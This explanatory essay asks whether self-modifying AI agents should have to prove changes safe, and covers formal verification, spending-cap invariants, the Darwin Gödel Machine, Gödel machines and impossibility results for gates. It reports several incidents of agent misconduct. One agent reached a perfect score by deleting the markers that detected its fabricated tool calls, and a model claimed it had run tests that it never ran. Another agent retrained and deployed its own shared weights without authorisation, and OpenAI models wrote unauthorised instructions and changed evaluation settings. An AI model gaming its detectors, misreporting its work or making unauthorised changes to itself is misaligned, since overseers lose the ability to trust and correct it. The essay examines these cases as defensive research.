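# Should AI agents have to prove a change safe before they modify their own code, scaffolds or training pipelines?

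## What is a proof gate, and what would it check?

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it act over many steps. The model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training. The software, called the scaffold or harness, assembles the model's input text, runs the commands the model outputs, keeps notes between sessions and decides when to stop. Most of the scaffold is ordinary code, and many agents routinely write code, so an agent can edit the programs that run it.

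Self-modification covers any change an agent makes to its own scaffold, weights or training pipeline, or to those of its successor, the version that runs after the change. A gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects the change before it takes effect. A typical gate runs tests and compares scores. A proof gate requires a mathematical proof that the changed program still has some stated property, and a small separate program checks that proof step by step. If the check fails, the old version keeps running. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes three parts: a substrate (the system that changes), a gate, and a proposer who supplies both the change and the evidence for it. The proposer doesn't have to be trusted, and can be a person, a language model or a search program.

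The question has become practical because agents now edit their own scaffolds and AI has made proofs much faster to write. Zoe Paraskevopoulou's *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that a coding agent wrote a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in roughly four days, while a comparable handwritten proof had taken several months.

### What an agent can change

*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) divides a running agent into the model, the harness and the final assessment, which consists of the scoring and records that determine whether a task succeeded. Under this scheme, an agent may rewrite the harness, including any critic inside it that comments on drafts, but never the final assessment. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ranks changes by depth, from notes and tools through the agent's architecture to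 the model's parameters, because a deeper change can affect more decisions and is harder to trace or undo. A slightly finer division helps for a proof gate because the parts differ in how much anyone could prove about them.

| What changes | An example | What a proof could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tools | A new standing instruction; a script for reading spreadsheets | The script's behaviour, but not how the model will respond to the instruction |
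| Scaffold code | A scheduler that runs several model calls at once | Limits on spending, file access or network access |
| Training code and data | A new reward function; training examples the agent wrote | The code's arithmetic, but not what a model learns from it |
| Weights | A freshly trained model | Very little that resembles "behaves safely" |
| The evaluator | A different test suite or scoring rule | That old and new scores agree on stated cases |
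| The gate | A new proof checker or acceptance rule | That the new gate accepts nothing the old one would have refused |

Existing systems already make some of the changes listed far down this table. The agent in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) edits all the source code that runs it, while the model stays frozen. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that updates both its scaffold and its weights.

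The evaluator and the gate need separate treatment from the rest of the agent's code. An agent that can edit its own spending limit, or the program enforcing it, does not really have a limit. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) states a corollary about self-rewriting programs that a safety rule stored where the program can write is open to rewriting, and so is any evaluator that protects the rule. An unconditional guarantee therefore needs a boundary outside the program. The research agent in Ganesan's *Infinity Machine* (2026) may propose edits to its prompts, tools and skills, but it cannot write to the part that holds the scorers, the gate and the budget. Amin's design is more permissive. It lets even a gate's acceptance policy change if the change passes another gate one level up, but the program that checks the proofs stays fixed.

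### Specifications, proofs and checkers

Before anyone can prove that a program is correct, somebody has to write a specification, which states what "correct" means in a language precise enough for a machine. Leonardo de Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) gives an example that uses Lean, a programming language and system for writing and checking proofs that de Moura created. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that maintains Lean, had a general-purpose AI convert the compression library zlib into Lean and prove that, for every input under a gigabyte and at every compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. Tests would have covered only the inputs tried. But the theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so a "compressor" that copied its input unchanged could also satisfy it.

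Formal verification means proving such things and having a machine check the proof. For a system that runs indefinitely, the specification is often an invariant, a property that must hold in every state the system can reach. The usual proof shows that the property holds at the start and that every possible step that begins with the property true also ends with it true. If both are shown, no sequence of steps, however long, can break the property.

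Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A formal proof is a finite chain of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a rule from a fixed list, and the proof checker confirms them one at a time. If a proof has 50 steps and ten plausible moves were available at each, a blind search has 10<sup>50</sup> candidate chains to consider, while the checker only has to examine 50 steps. Search can also fail because, as Paraskevopoulou recounts, Turing and Church showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. A proof gate avoids this problem because the agent has to find the proof, however it can, and the gate only checks it.

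A proof gate is meant to be sound, which means it never accepts a change that lacks the required property. In exchange, it gives up completeness, the guarantee of accepting every change that has the property. The gate therefore rejects a harmless edit if the agent cannot find a proof in time.

Soundness depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct, without proof, for the guarantee to hold. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists what must still be trusted after its strictest procedure, which runs a proof through several independently written checkers. The logic must be consistent, the sandbox that builds the proof must be secure, the tool that compares statement and proof must work, and the checkers must not all share a bug. A human must also have stated the right theorem because, according to the manual, Lean can establish that someone has proved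 a statement, but not that it is the statement they meant.

That matters more when an AI writes the proof. Paraskevopoulou warns that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove, and the Lean manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. The manual recommends that a trusted party write the theorem in a separate file and that the tool check that the submitted proof is for exactly that theorem. So in a proof gate, the evaluator has to keep the specification where the agent can't change it.

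### From tests to proofs

A gate can require full proof, which is the most demanding kind of evidence, or one of several kinds that take less work. Tests run the changed program on chosen inputs. They are quick and catch many mistakes, but they cover only the cases somebody thought to try. In a type check, the compiler inspects the source code and rejects whole classes of mistakes, whatever the inputs. This takes almost no effort per change, but it works only for properties that the type system can express.

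Automatic solvers take a property written as a logical formula and search for a case that violates it, with no human guidance. They can settle many routine questions in seconds. De Moura complains that they are brittle, because a proof that depends on a solver's heuristics often breaks when the solver is updated or when a developer rewords the specification without changing its meaning. In a full proof, a person or an AI writes out the argument and a small checker confirms all of it. Full proofs can handle far richer properties, but they take the most work.

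A gate can also combine these. The runtime in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) has machine-readable acceptance tests for each new capability, plus a machine check of its safety-critical core. That check applies to a model of the system, so its result holds for the running code only as far as the code matches the model. A system can use a proof checker without having a proof gate. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), theorem-proving agents rewrite their own workflow, and Lean's proof check alone determines whether a theorem counts as solved. But Lean doesn't check a rewritten agent's code, which only has to run and pass some basic tests before the agent can attempt theorems.

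### A spending cap, worked through

Suppose an agent's scaffold must keep total spending at or below 100. Let *s* be the amount spent so far and *c* the price of the next model call, and assume for now that the price is available to the scaffold before the call. The original code makes one call at a time. If *s* + *c* ≤ 100, it makes the call and adds *c* to *s*. Otherwise it refuses the call. The invariant is *s* ≤ 100. It holds at the start because *s* is 0, and it holds after each step because the code either leaves *s* unchanged or replaces it with *s* + *c* after confirming that *s* + *c* ≤ 100.

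Now the agent proposes to save time by running calls in parallel, with each call checked against the total when it starts. Suppose 90 is already spent and two calls of 8 start together. Each check adds 8 to 90, gets 98 and passes. When both calls complete, the total is 106. With ten such calls, it would be 170.

The existing tests make calls one after another, and they still pass. The first call takes the total from 90 to 98, and the scaffold refuses the second because 98 + 8 is 106. The proof is another matter. Each call read an old total, call it *t*, and the code established that *t* + *c* ≤ 100. But by the time the call finishes, other calls may have raised the real total *s* above *t*. The prover must show *s* + *c* ≤ 100 from *t* + *c* ≤ 100 and *s* ≥ *t*, and it does not follow. The values *t* = 90, *s* = 98, *c* = 8 are a counterexample. So the agent has no proof to submit and the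 gate rejects the change. (This works only if the proof system's account of the program includes calls that overlap. If it assumes one call at a time, the old proof goes through and is worthless.)

The scaffold can fix this by reserving money before spending it. Let *r* be the total reserved by calls in progress. A new call may start only if *s* + *r* + *c* ≤ 100, and the check and the reservation happen as one indivisible step. When the call ends, the scaffold subtracts *c* from *r* and adds the actual cost, at most *c*, to *s*. This never raises *s* + *r*, so *s* + *r* ≤ 100 is an invariant and spending never exceeds the cap. With 90 spent, the first call reserves 8 and the second does not start. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a runtime that controls what agents may do, also distinguishes a reservation from a preliminary check that holds no money.

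This bug occurs in practice. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 110 cases of overspending or missing budget controls from the public issue trackers of agent software, and 11 of them involve parallel sub-agents in this way. Khan then reproduced the bug with three simultaneous calls, each using 23 units against a cap of 60. In all 30 trials, all three calls passed the check and the total came to 69. The trials were nearly identical by design, so they show how the bug works but not how often it occurs. With a lock and a reservation, none of 30 trials exceeded the cap. Khan also wrote the faulty version in Rust, a language whose type checker can prevent two parts of a program from using the same value, and the compiler rejected it. A correctly locked counter kept to the cap just as well, so the type check's contribution was to stop the faulty version from compiling.

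Even a proved cap limits only a number inside the program. If the agent starts a call that the provider bills to another account, *s* does not change and the theorem remains true. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, the documentation of a commercial gateway for model calls, notes that its per-agent budget covers only calls that come from the agent, so a call under a user's own identity falls outside it. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes session counters that expire after an hour by default, after which the count restarts even though the money has been spent. Khan lists further assumptions behind the cap in *Token Budgets*: the price estimate must never be too low, the provider must report usage truthfully, and rates must not change mid-session. For some models, the provider also bills for hidden reasoning that the estimate does not bound. These gaps are not flaws in the proof, and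 a better specification could cover some of them, but no proof about the scaffold can establish that the provider bills honestly.

### Keeping a property and getting better

One of Khan's trials shows that a program can preserve an invariant without doing any work. Khan divided the cap of 60 among three sub-agents, giving each 20, but every call had to reserve 31. The program therefore refused every call and spent nothing. Since it stayed within the cap, a proof gate that checked only the cap would have passed it.

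"This change preserves the property" and "this change is an improvement" are different claims. The first means that if the invariant holds before any step of the new program, it holds afterwards. This is a claim about code, so it can be proved formally. The second means that the new agent will score higher on average than the old one over the tasks it will meet. Proving this would require a formal description of those future tasks and of how the model will behave on them, and nobody has either for a general-purpose agent. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) drop the demand for formal proof of improvement for much the same reason, since learning systems yield only noisy measurements, and require statistical evidence instead. Wei and colleagues also make the distinction, using "self-evolution" for the process of change and "self-improvement" for a gain that a comparison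 has shown.

The two claims also differ in whether they still hold after many rounds of changes. In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Adam Chlipala considers a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) that repeatedly compiles itself. If a proof shows that the compiler preserves the behaviour of every program it translates, then by induction the guarantee holds after any number of rounds. Measured performance has no such guarantee, because small drops can add up. Ganesan's gate lets an agent's test scores fall by up to 0.03 per change, to allow for noise, so ten accepted changes could in principle lower them by 0.3.

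A gate can require both proof and measurement. *Loom in Lean* (2026), a blog post about building a self-improving agent, proposes using the Lean proof checker to determine whether a change is safe and correct, and measurement to determine whether it helps. The agent would search for improvements only among changes that have already passed the checker.

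## How do agents modify themselves today, and what has gone wrong?

Most self-modifying agents today rely only on measured performance to judge their changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known one, a coding agent that edits its own scaffold and tests each new version on programming tasks. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would rewrite its own code only after proving the rewrite beneficial. Zhang and colleagues dropped the proof requirement because they considered such proofs impossible in practice.

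### The Darwin Gödel Machine's loop

The system starts with one deliberately simple agent. It consists of a language model, whose weights never change, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. The system also keeps an archive of agents, which at first holds only this one. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. A high score makes an agent a likelier pick and a large number of working offspring makes it a less likely one, but every agent keeps some chance.
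2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. The parent receives that proposal as an ordinary coding task and carries it out on its own code. The result is a new agent, the child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, to show that it can still edit code. If it can, it goes on to a larger set, and the strongest children get more tasks still, because scores on small sets are noisy.
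5. If the child's code runs and the child can still edit a codebase, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

The last step includes a loose gate, which a child can pass without outscoring its parent. This turned out to be useful, since the best agent's lineage includes two versions that scored below their parents. A gate that required every change to raise the score would have rejected both.

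Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. SWE-bench tests agents on real bug reports from open-source Python projects. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These figures are now out of date. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, lists SWE-bench among the benchmarks that leading models have saturated, meaning they score about as high as the test allows.

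The agent made improvements that a human engineer might make. It gave itself a more precise editing tool, and it began making several attempts at each task and using another model call to choose the best one. These changes also worked with other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during the run, the original scaffold scored 19.0% and the evolved one scored 59.5%.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether self-modification caused the gains. When the original agent, rather than its improved versions, wrote all the changes, the gains soon tapered off. When the system kept only the latest working version instead of an archive, one bad edit made later progress harder. The agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, from the same year, also edited its own code, and its score on a random subset of SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53%.

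### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues then applied the same loop to a reliability problem. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running anything. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed, though it hadn't run any of them.

To detect this, the scaffold added markers to its record of each real tool call. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call, and the agent lost points. An agent could score up to 2 points on each of three tasks. It earned the first point if its log contained no fabricated calls, and could then earn the second if every model call included real tool use. The experimenters told the agents not to change the markers. They also hid the checking code, because agents gamed the score more often when they could see the code.

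Two agents stood out over 150 rounds. One scored 1.67 and reduced the fabrication. The other reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, one of which replaced the markers with a differently structured record of each call. A comment in the new code describes this as a change of format. The model went on inventing tool calls, but it no longer had markers to imitate, so the detector found nothing.

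Nobody can tell from the edit whether the model meant to defeat the detector or was tidying up, and the score was the same either way. This is one case from one run, but it shows a gap in the usual advice to keep the evaluator where the agent cannot write to it. The detector's code was out of the agent's reach and never changed, but it read a log that the agent's code produced, so the agent could change the result by changing the log. A gate based on the score would also have selected this agent over the one that had made real progress.

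### What newer systems can change

The Darwin Gödel Machine left three things fixed: the model's weights, the rule for choosing parents and the overall procedure for producing and testing new versions. Later systems have made each of them modifiable.

*HyperAgents* (2026), from Meta, argues that a fixed, handcrafted improvement procedure limits how fast a system can improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine could rely on such a procedure because its tasks and its self-modification were both coding, so an agent that got better at its tasks also got better at modifying itself. *HyperAgents* makes the modification procedure itself editable, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits it with gains across different domains. A gate may therefore have to check changes written by different code each time.

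The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the search chooses agents to build on. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it rates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants, so an agent can rate highly because of what its descendants achieve. The survey also covers Live-SWE-agent, a 2025 system that rewrites its scaffold, mainly its tools, while working on a task. A gate for that kind of agent would have to decide mid-task, which is hard if the proof takes hours to find.

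Other systems change the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights directly and became 6.6 points more accurate. Smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves.

doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) reports on an agent that works inside another network's training run. It reads the network's internal state, diagnoses what the network is failing to learn and then changes the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture while learning continues. The agent also builds the tools it uses for this. A gate on the finished network would come after dozens of such decisions had already had their effect, so it would have to check each intervention as the agent made it, or else the rules under which the agent could intervene.

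### How much of their own development the laboratories hand to AI

Outside the research prototypes, AI companies use agents to write much of the software their next models depend on. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude, up 50 percentage points in six months.

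These figures cover the whole codebase, so they don't show how much of the training pipeline is Claude's work. In a more relevant test, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how slow the original code was, so we shouldn't expect a real training run to speed up as much. But the task is a small version of an agent editing a training pipeline, where changes must pass tests to be accepted.

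Claude also does some of the research. Anthropic gave a group of agents the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

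It is less clear how well models judge what to do next. When shown points in real research sessions where a person had taken a wrong turn, Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64% of the time. Where the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, the share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by the autumn of 2025 and has since reached 75%, with human developers reviewing the code. Yet in October 2026 Google DeepMind reported, according to the news site Decrypt, that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The figures are compatible because a change can need a human even if AI wrote every line, as when an engineer sets an agent a task, corrects it once and approves the result.

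People are still involved in approving most changes at these companies, and they are struggling to keep up. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown. Requiring machine-checked proofs would help even if every agent were well-behaved, because a proof checker can check more changes in a day than a human reviewer can.

### A repair that retrained the agent

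In September 2026, Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, published *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which describes an agent that retrained the model it was running on without being asked.

The experiment used two instances of one open-weights model, meaning a model whose weights the user holds and can retrain. One instance powered a coding agent. The other powered the application that the agent had to maintain, which translated plain-English requests into kelp, a query language Irregular had invented for the experiment. For example, if a user asked for a new column containing each rating minus 1.09, the application should produce a line of kelp that adds it. The application initially scored 0% on a held-out set of queries.

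The experimenters told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. They didn't mention training, weights or deployment, but the agent had access to the application's code, local evaluation tools, the model's weights, the software for training them, and the pipeline for deploying new models.

The agent concluded that the shared model was the source of the problem. It fine-tuned the model (trained the existing weights further on new examples) and deployed the result. Because the application and the agent used the same stored weights, this replaced both the application's model and the model that every future instance of the agent would run on.

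Training the model was a reasonable engineering choice, because it lacked knowledge of kelp and training is a standard way to teach a model something. The experiment does not show that the agent wanted to change itself. The agent and the application shared weights, so fixing the application changed the agent as a side effect. Irregular is worried because training a model and deploying one can each be legitimate, but together they produced a lasting change that nobody had separately authorised.

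Whether agents proposed fine-tuning depended heavily on circumstances. They were more likely to propose it when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely when the application's own code offered a clear fix. More capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code repository suggested training, but they were less reliable at carrying out the whole update. Irregular built this environment so that retraining was possible, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary companies. But a company that hosts one capable model and uses it for several jobs could easily create the same conditions.

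The retraining also had effects beyond the repair. Irregular showed that an updated model could learn sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the original source. In another demonstration, self-modification removed a refusal that the model had learned. Either change would affect every service and coding agent that used the shared model, including those with no connection to kelp.

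OpenAI has also reported unauthorised changes by its models. During training, some models wrote unauthorised instructions into the summaries that carry a long task forward when the model's input is reset, according to Popular AI's *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (2026). OpenAI found 27 such summaries in one training run, and at least one affected later behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents also changed evaluation settings on the company's own computers, shortly after an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines that attack.

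### Which failures a written property could have covered

These cases involve four kinds of failure: broken code, a weakened evaluator, an unauthorised change and an unforeseen change in behaviour. Some would have been much easier than others to rule out with a property written down beforehand.

Broken code is the easiest failure to address with a specification. One of the most productive edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run gave the agent a tool that replaces one passage in a file with another. According to its description, the tool should fail if the old passage is missing or appears more than once. That is nearly a specification already. If the old passage appears exactly once, the tool replaces it and changes nothing else. Otherwise, it leaves the file unchanged.

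The published code does not quite meet that requirement. It counts occurrences with a standard Python function that ignores overlaps. In the text "aaa", the passage "aa" occurs at two positions, but the function returns 1, so the tool replaces the first. The agent wrote tests for a passage that occurs once, one that is missing and one that repeats, but none of them includes overlapping repeats. An attempt to prove the code correct would have failed at this point. But the bug would rarely matter outside unusual cases such as runs of blank lines, and the agent improved a great deal with it in place. Requiring a proof would have delayed one of the run's best ideas until the agent fixed a bug that may never have made it fail a task.

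The removal of the markers makes a stronger case for requiring proof. The experimenters had already stated the property in English when they told the agents to leave the markers alone. Formally, the property is that whenever the scaffold runs a tool, it writes the marked record of that call to the log. The agent's edit deleted the lines that did this, so the agent could not have proved that the edited scaffold had the property.

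The property is narrow, because an agent could keep the markers and still hide fabricated calls, for instance by deleting them from the log before the detector reads it. A broader rule against altering the model's text would prevent this, but it would probably also have blocked some legitimate work, since one strategy in the line leading to the 1.67 agent was to strip out tool calls that had never happened. A simpler remedy is to move the logging out of the agent's code, so that the agent doesn't have to prove anything about it.

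To prevent unauthorised changes, the property to prove would concern permissions. For example, the serving software could be required to load only weights whose digital fingerprint a named person has approved. This rule can be proved because it concerns ordinary code, and it would have stopped the deployment in Irregular's experiment whatever the agent's reasons. Access controls could enforce the same rule without a proof, but a proof would add assurance that the software can't bypass them. Somebody has to think of the rule first, though, and the agent in that experiment broke no stated rule. The instructions in OpenAI's summaries are harder to deal with because they are free text. A property could guarantee that a summary never grants new permissions, but not that a later model won't follow instructions in it.

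Proof cannot rule out most unforeseen changes in behaviour. The leak of sensitive information is a partial exception, because a proof that the training process never reads certain files, or anything derived from them, would show that the weights could not have absorbed their contents from that training. The lost refusal came from the effect of training on the whole model, and nobody has a formal statement of "still refuses what it used to refuse" that a checker could apply to billions of weights. Proving the training code correct would not have helped. A test before deployment might have caught the problem, but testers would have had to think of checking refusals after a repair to a query translator.

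## Could an agent be required to prove that every change is an improvement?

The strictest rule for a self-modifying agent would let it change itself only after proving that the change makes it better. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives a complete design for such an agent. It is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to their own provability. A Gödel machine similarly has to prove things about its own code, including the code that searches for proofs.

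### How the Gödel machine works

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side, a policy and a proof searcher. The policy interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for ways to rewrite the software and for proofs that the rewrites are worth making. A rewrite can replace the policy, the proof searcher or both.

The machine begins with a list of axioms, which are statements it takes as true without proof. Some describe the hardware, for example that a certain counter goes up by one on every cycle unless the program jumps elsewhere. Others describe all of the starting software, including the axioms themselves, which is possible because a program can contain a routine that prints the whole program. The environment axioms describe what is known about how the world reacts to the machine's outputs, for instance by listing the probability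 distributions that might govern it. The utility axioms define the goal, which in Schmidhuber's main example is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The list also includes the usual rules of arithmetic and probability.

The proof searcher works by testing small programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to two earlier lines, so an invalid step can't get in. Each round doubles the time that every program gets, with the largest shares going to those that were likeliest at the outset. The search succeeds when one of them proves a theorem of this form about a particular rewrite and a particular moment *t*:

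*expected utility if the machine switches to the new code at time t > expected utility if it does not*

The moment *t* has to be slightly in the future because checking the theorem and preparing the switch take time. If *t* arrives before both are done, the machine keeps its current code and continues searching.

The proof can establish the inequality without calculating either side. Suppose a rewrite takes one second and makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast for the next 50 years. It may be easy to prove that this is worth the second it takes, even if nobody can calculate how much reward the machine will collect in that time.

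Schmidhuber also proves that any switch made this way is "globally optimal", in the sense that it takes the value of waiting into account. The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of keeping the present software, which would go on searching and might find something better. If a rewrite would bring a small gain today but block a much larger one next week, the inequality is false, and the machine should not be able to prove it.

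This is weaker than it sounds, because the switch only has to be better than waiting for the machine's own searcher to find another rewrite. If that searcher is slow, waiting gains little, and a mediocre rewrite can count as optimal. Schmidhuber's theorem also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, meaning they never lead to a contradiction. They must also be true for the switch to be a good idea in the real world. A machine with consistent but false axioms about its environment could prove that a disastrous rewrite is an improvement.

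A proof of improvement also doesn't protect anything that the utility function leaves out. The machine may even replace its utility function if the new one is better according to the old one. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment where the machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible. There it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. So a rule that requires only improvement can allow its own removal. A variant requires proof only that a rewrite does not lower expected utility, so it has the same problem.

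### Why nobody has built a useful one

Three years after the original design, Schmidhuber acknowledged in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that practical Gödel machines did not yet exist and would probably need a careful choice of starting axioms and proof searcher. Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, then worked on an implementation. Muehlhauser interviewed him about his progress in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013).

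Steunebrink had built Sleight, a virtual machine (a program that imitates a computer) on which running code can read and rewrite any part of itself. Code could interrupt itself for inspection at about 50 million points per second on an ordinary desktop computer. A program could easily cripple itself by rewriting its own code, but it couldn't crash the virtual machine. Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved.

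Steunebrink was still working on a description of the system's own behaviour that the system could reason about. Automated theorem provers generally rely on the facts staying the same while they run. In a Gödel machine, the prover is part of the running program it is reasoning about, so the facts change with every step it takes. Schmidhuber's design partly deals with this by not treating a piece of memory as an observed fact if reading it would change it. Steunebrink also mentioned a possible obstacle in Löb's theorem, which limits what a logic can prove about its own proofs. He was not very optimistic that anyone could switch on an "ultimate algorithm" and wait. He thought people would probably have to raise such systems more like children, with frequent tests and corrections, and was also working on that approach.

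Provers are much better than they were in 2013, and AI now writes long proofs about software in days. The axioms are the harder problem today. A coding agent might try to prove that an edit to its scaffold will help it fix more bugs. The environment axioms would have to give the probability of each kind of bug report it might receive, and the proof would have to establish how a model with billions of weights responds to those reports before and after the edit. The hardware axioms cover this in principle, since the model only does arithmetic on weights stored in memory, but nobody knows how to get from that arithmetic to a useful theorem about fixing bugs.

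Schmidhuber replies to doubts about the uncertain real world that one can simply add the axioms of probability. That is true, and it works where the world is simple enough to describe. In one of his examples, all the reward comes from pressing a lever, and the machine's initial policy begins with a very long set-up phase. A short proof shows that the machine should skip the set-up and start pressing, but a general-purpose agent has no comparable description of its work.

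### A change that is good only if the gate rejects it

Any automatic gate would have limits, even with perfect axioms and unlimited computing power. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) asked whether a gate could accept every improvement and no other change. They treat every agent as a program and use a deliberately simple score. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1, and it scores 0 otherwise. An improvement is a change from a program that scores 0 to one that scores 1.

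The gate is a program that reads the old agent and the new one and always returns an answer. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. Their first theorem is that no gate is both. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a sound and complete gate exists. Take an old agent that stops and outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. Write a new agent that contains a copy of the gate and can read its own source code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a classical result about computation, guarantees that such a program exists.
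3. When the new agent runs, it first uses its copy of the gate to find out whether the gate would accept it as a replacement for the old agent. The gate always returns an answer, so this step finishes.
4. If the answer is "accept", the new agent outputs 0. If the answer is "reject", it outputs 1.

The gate cannot be both sound and complete. If it accepts the new agent, the agent scores 0 and is not an improvement, so the gate is not sound. If it rejects the new agent, the agent scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

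Under the theorem, a sound gate can still reject every bad change. It also rejects this candidate, and so loses one very odd improvement. The same argument works for almost any other score, such as average reward or the share of benchmark tasks solved. The score only has to depend on what the program does rather than how its code is written, and one possible behaviour must score higher than another.

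Much of this was already known from Rice's theorem, published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what a program computes, such as "outputs 1 when given 0". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Being an improvement on a particular old agent is one such property. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their first theorem close to a restatement of Rice's, but their proof also constructs the troublesome candidate explicitly. They have also formalized their main theorems in Lean.

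They also consider an easier task. Instead of judging every candidate, a search program receives a list of proposals and the code that generates the list, and only has to pick one improvement if there is any. This is impossible too. Suppose the first proposal is an agent that outputs 0 if the search program picks it and 1 if it doesn't, and all the other proposals are copies of the old agent. If the search program picks the first proposal, that agent outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If it picks a copy of the old agent, nothing has improved. If it picks nothing, the first proposal outputs 1, so the program has missed an improvement.

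Schmidhuber had already considered Rice's theorem in 2003 and was not worried by it. He answered that a Gödel machine ignores any improvement it cannot prove, and that humans are no better off. He added that Rice's theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine encounters only a limited number of events while it runs.

### How many improvements would a proof gate miss?

A gate that requires a valid proof of improvement for every change will accept only real improvements, if its logic proves only true statements. It also always returns an answer, because checking a given proof takes a finite number of steps. But Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many real improvements, however powerful the logic.

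To see why, imagine a program that goes through every possible text in order of length and checks whether each is a valid proof of improvement. Whenever it finds one, it prints the old and new agents. Left running forever, it would print every change that the gate could ever accept. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, someone could add those by hand to make a complete list of improvements.

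No program can print such a list, because it would solve a version of the halting problem. If a new agent certainly scores 1, replacing any other program *p* with it is an improvement exactly when *p* scores 0. We could then find out what *p* scores by running it alongside the listing program until either *p* outputs 1 or the replacement of *p* appears on the list, and one of these would eventually happen. This would settle whether any given program ever stops and outputs 1, and Turing showed that no algorithm can settle questions of this kind. The gate must therefore miss infinitely many improvements.

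With this simple score, the only improvements without a proof are those that replace an old agent that runs forever, in cases where the logic cannot prove that it does. If the new agent outputs 1, a record of its run proves it, and the same is true if the old agent stops with some other output. Most engineers would replace an agent that had shown no sign of stopping after a month, even without a proof that it never would. The gap is more serious for a score such as "gives the right answer on every possible input", because a new agent may meet that standard without any proof that it does.

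Adding randomness to the gate does not help. Suppose a gate flips ten coins before each decision and, for every change, is wrong at most a third of the time. The coins can fall in 1,024 ways. A second gate could run the first on all of them and accept the change if at least half of the runs accept it. At least two thirds of the runs accept a real improvement and at most one third accept anything else, so the second gate would always be right without using chance. It would then be sound and complete, and no such gate can exist. The argument works for any number of coins.

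Keeping the gate's code secret makes an attack harder, because the proposer can't copy the code into a candidate. But a candidate that defeats the gate still exists, and each acceptance or rejection reveals something about how the gate decides. The proposer may eventually be able to predict the gate's decisions well enough to build that candidate. Making the gate's behaviour depend on its past decisions doesn't solve the problem, because some candidate defeats it in each state it can reach.

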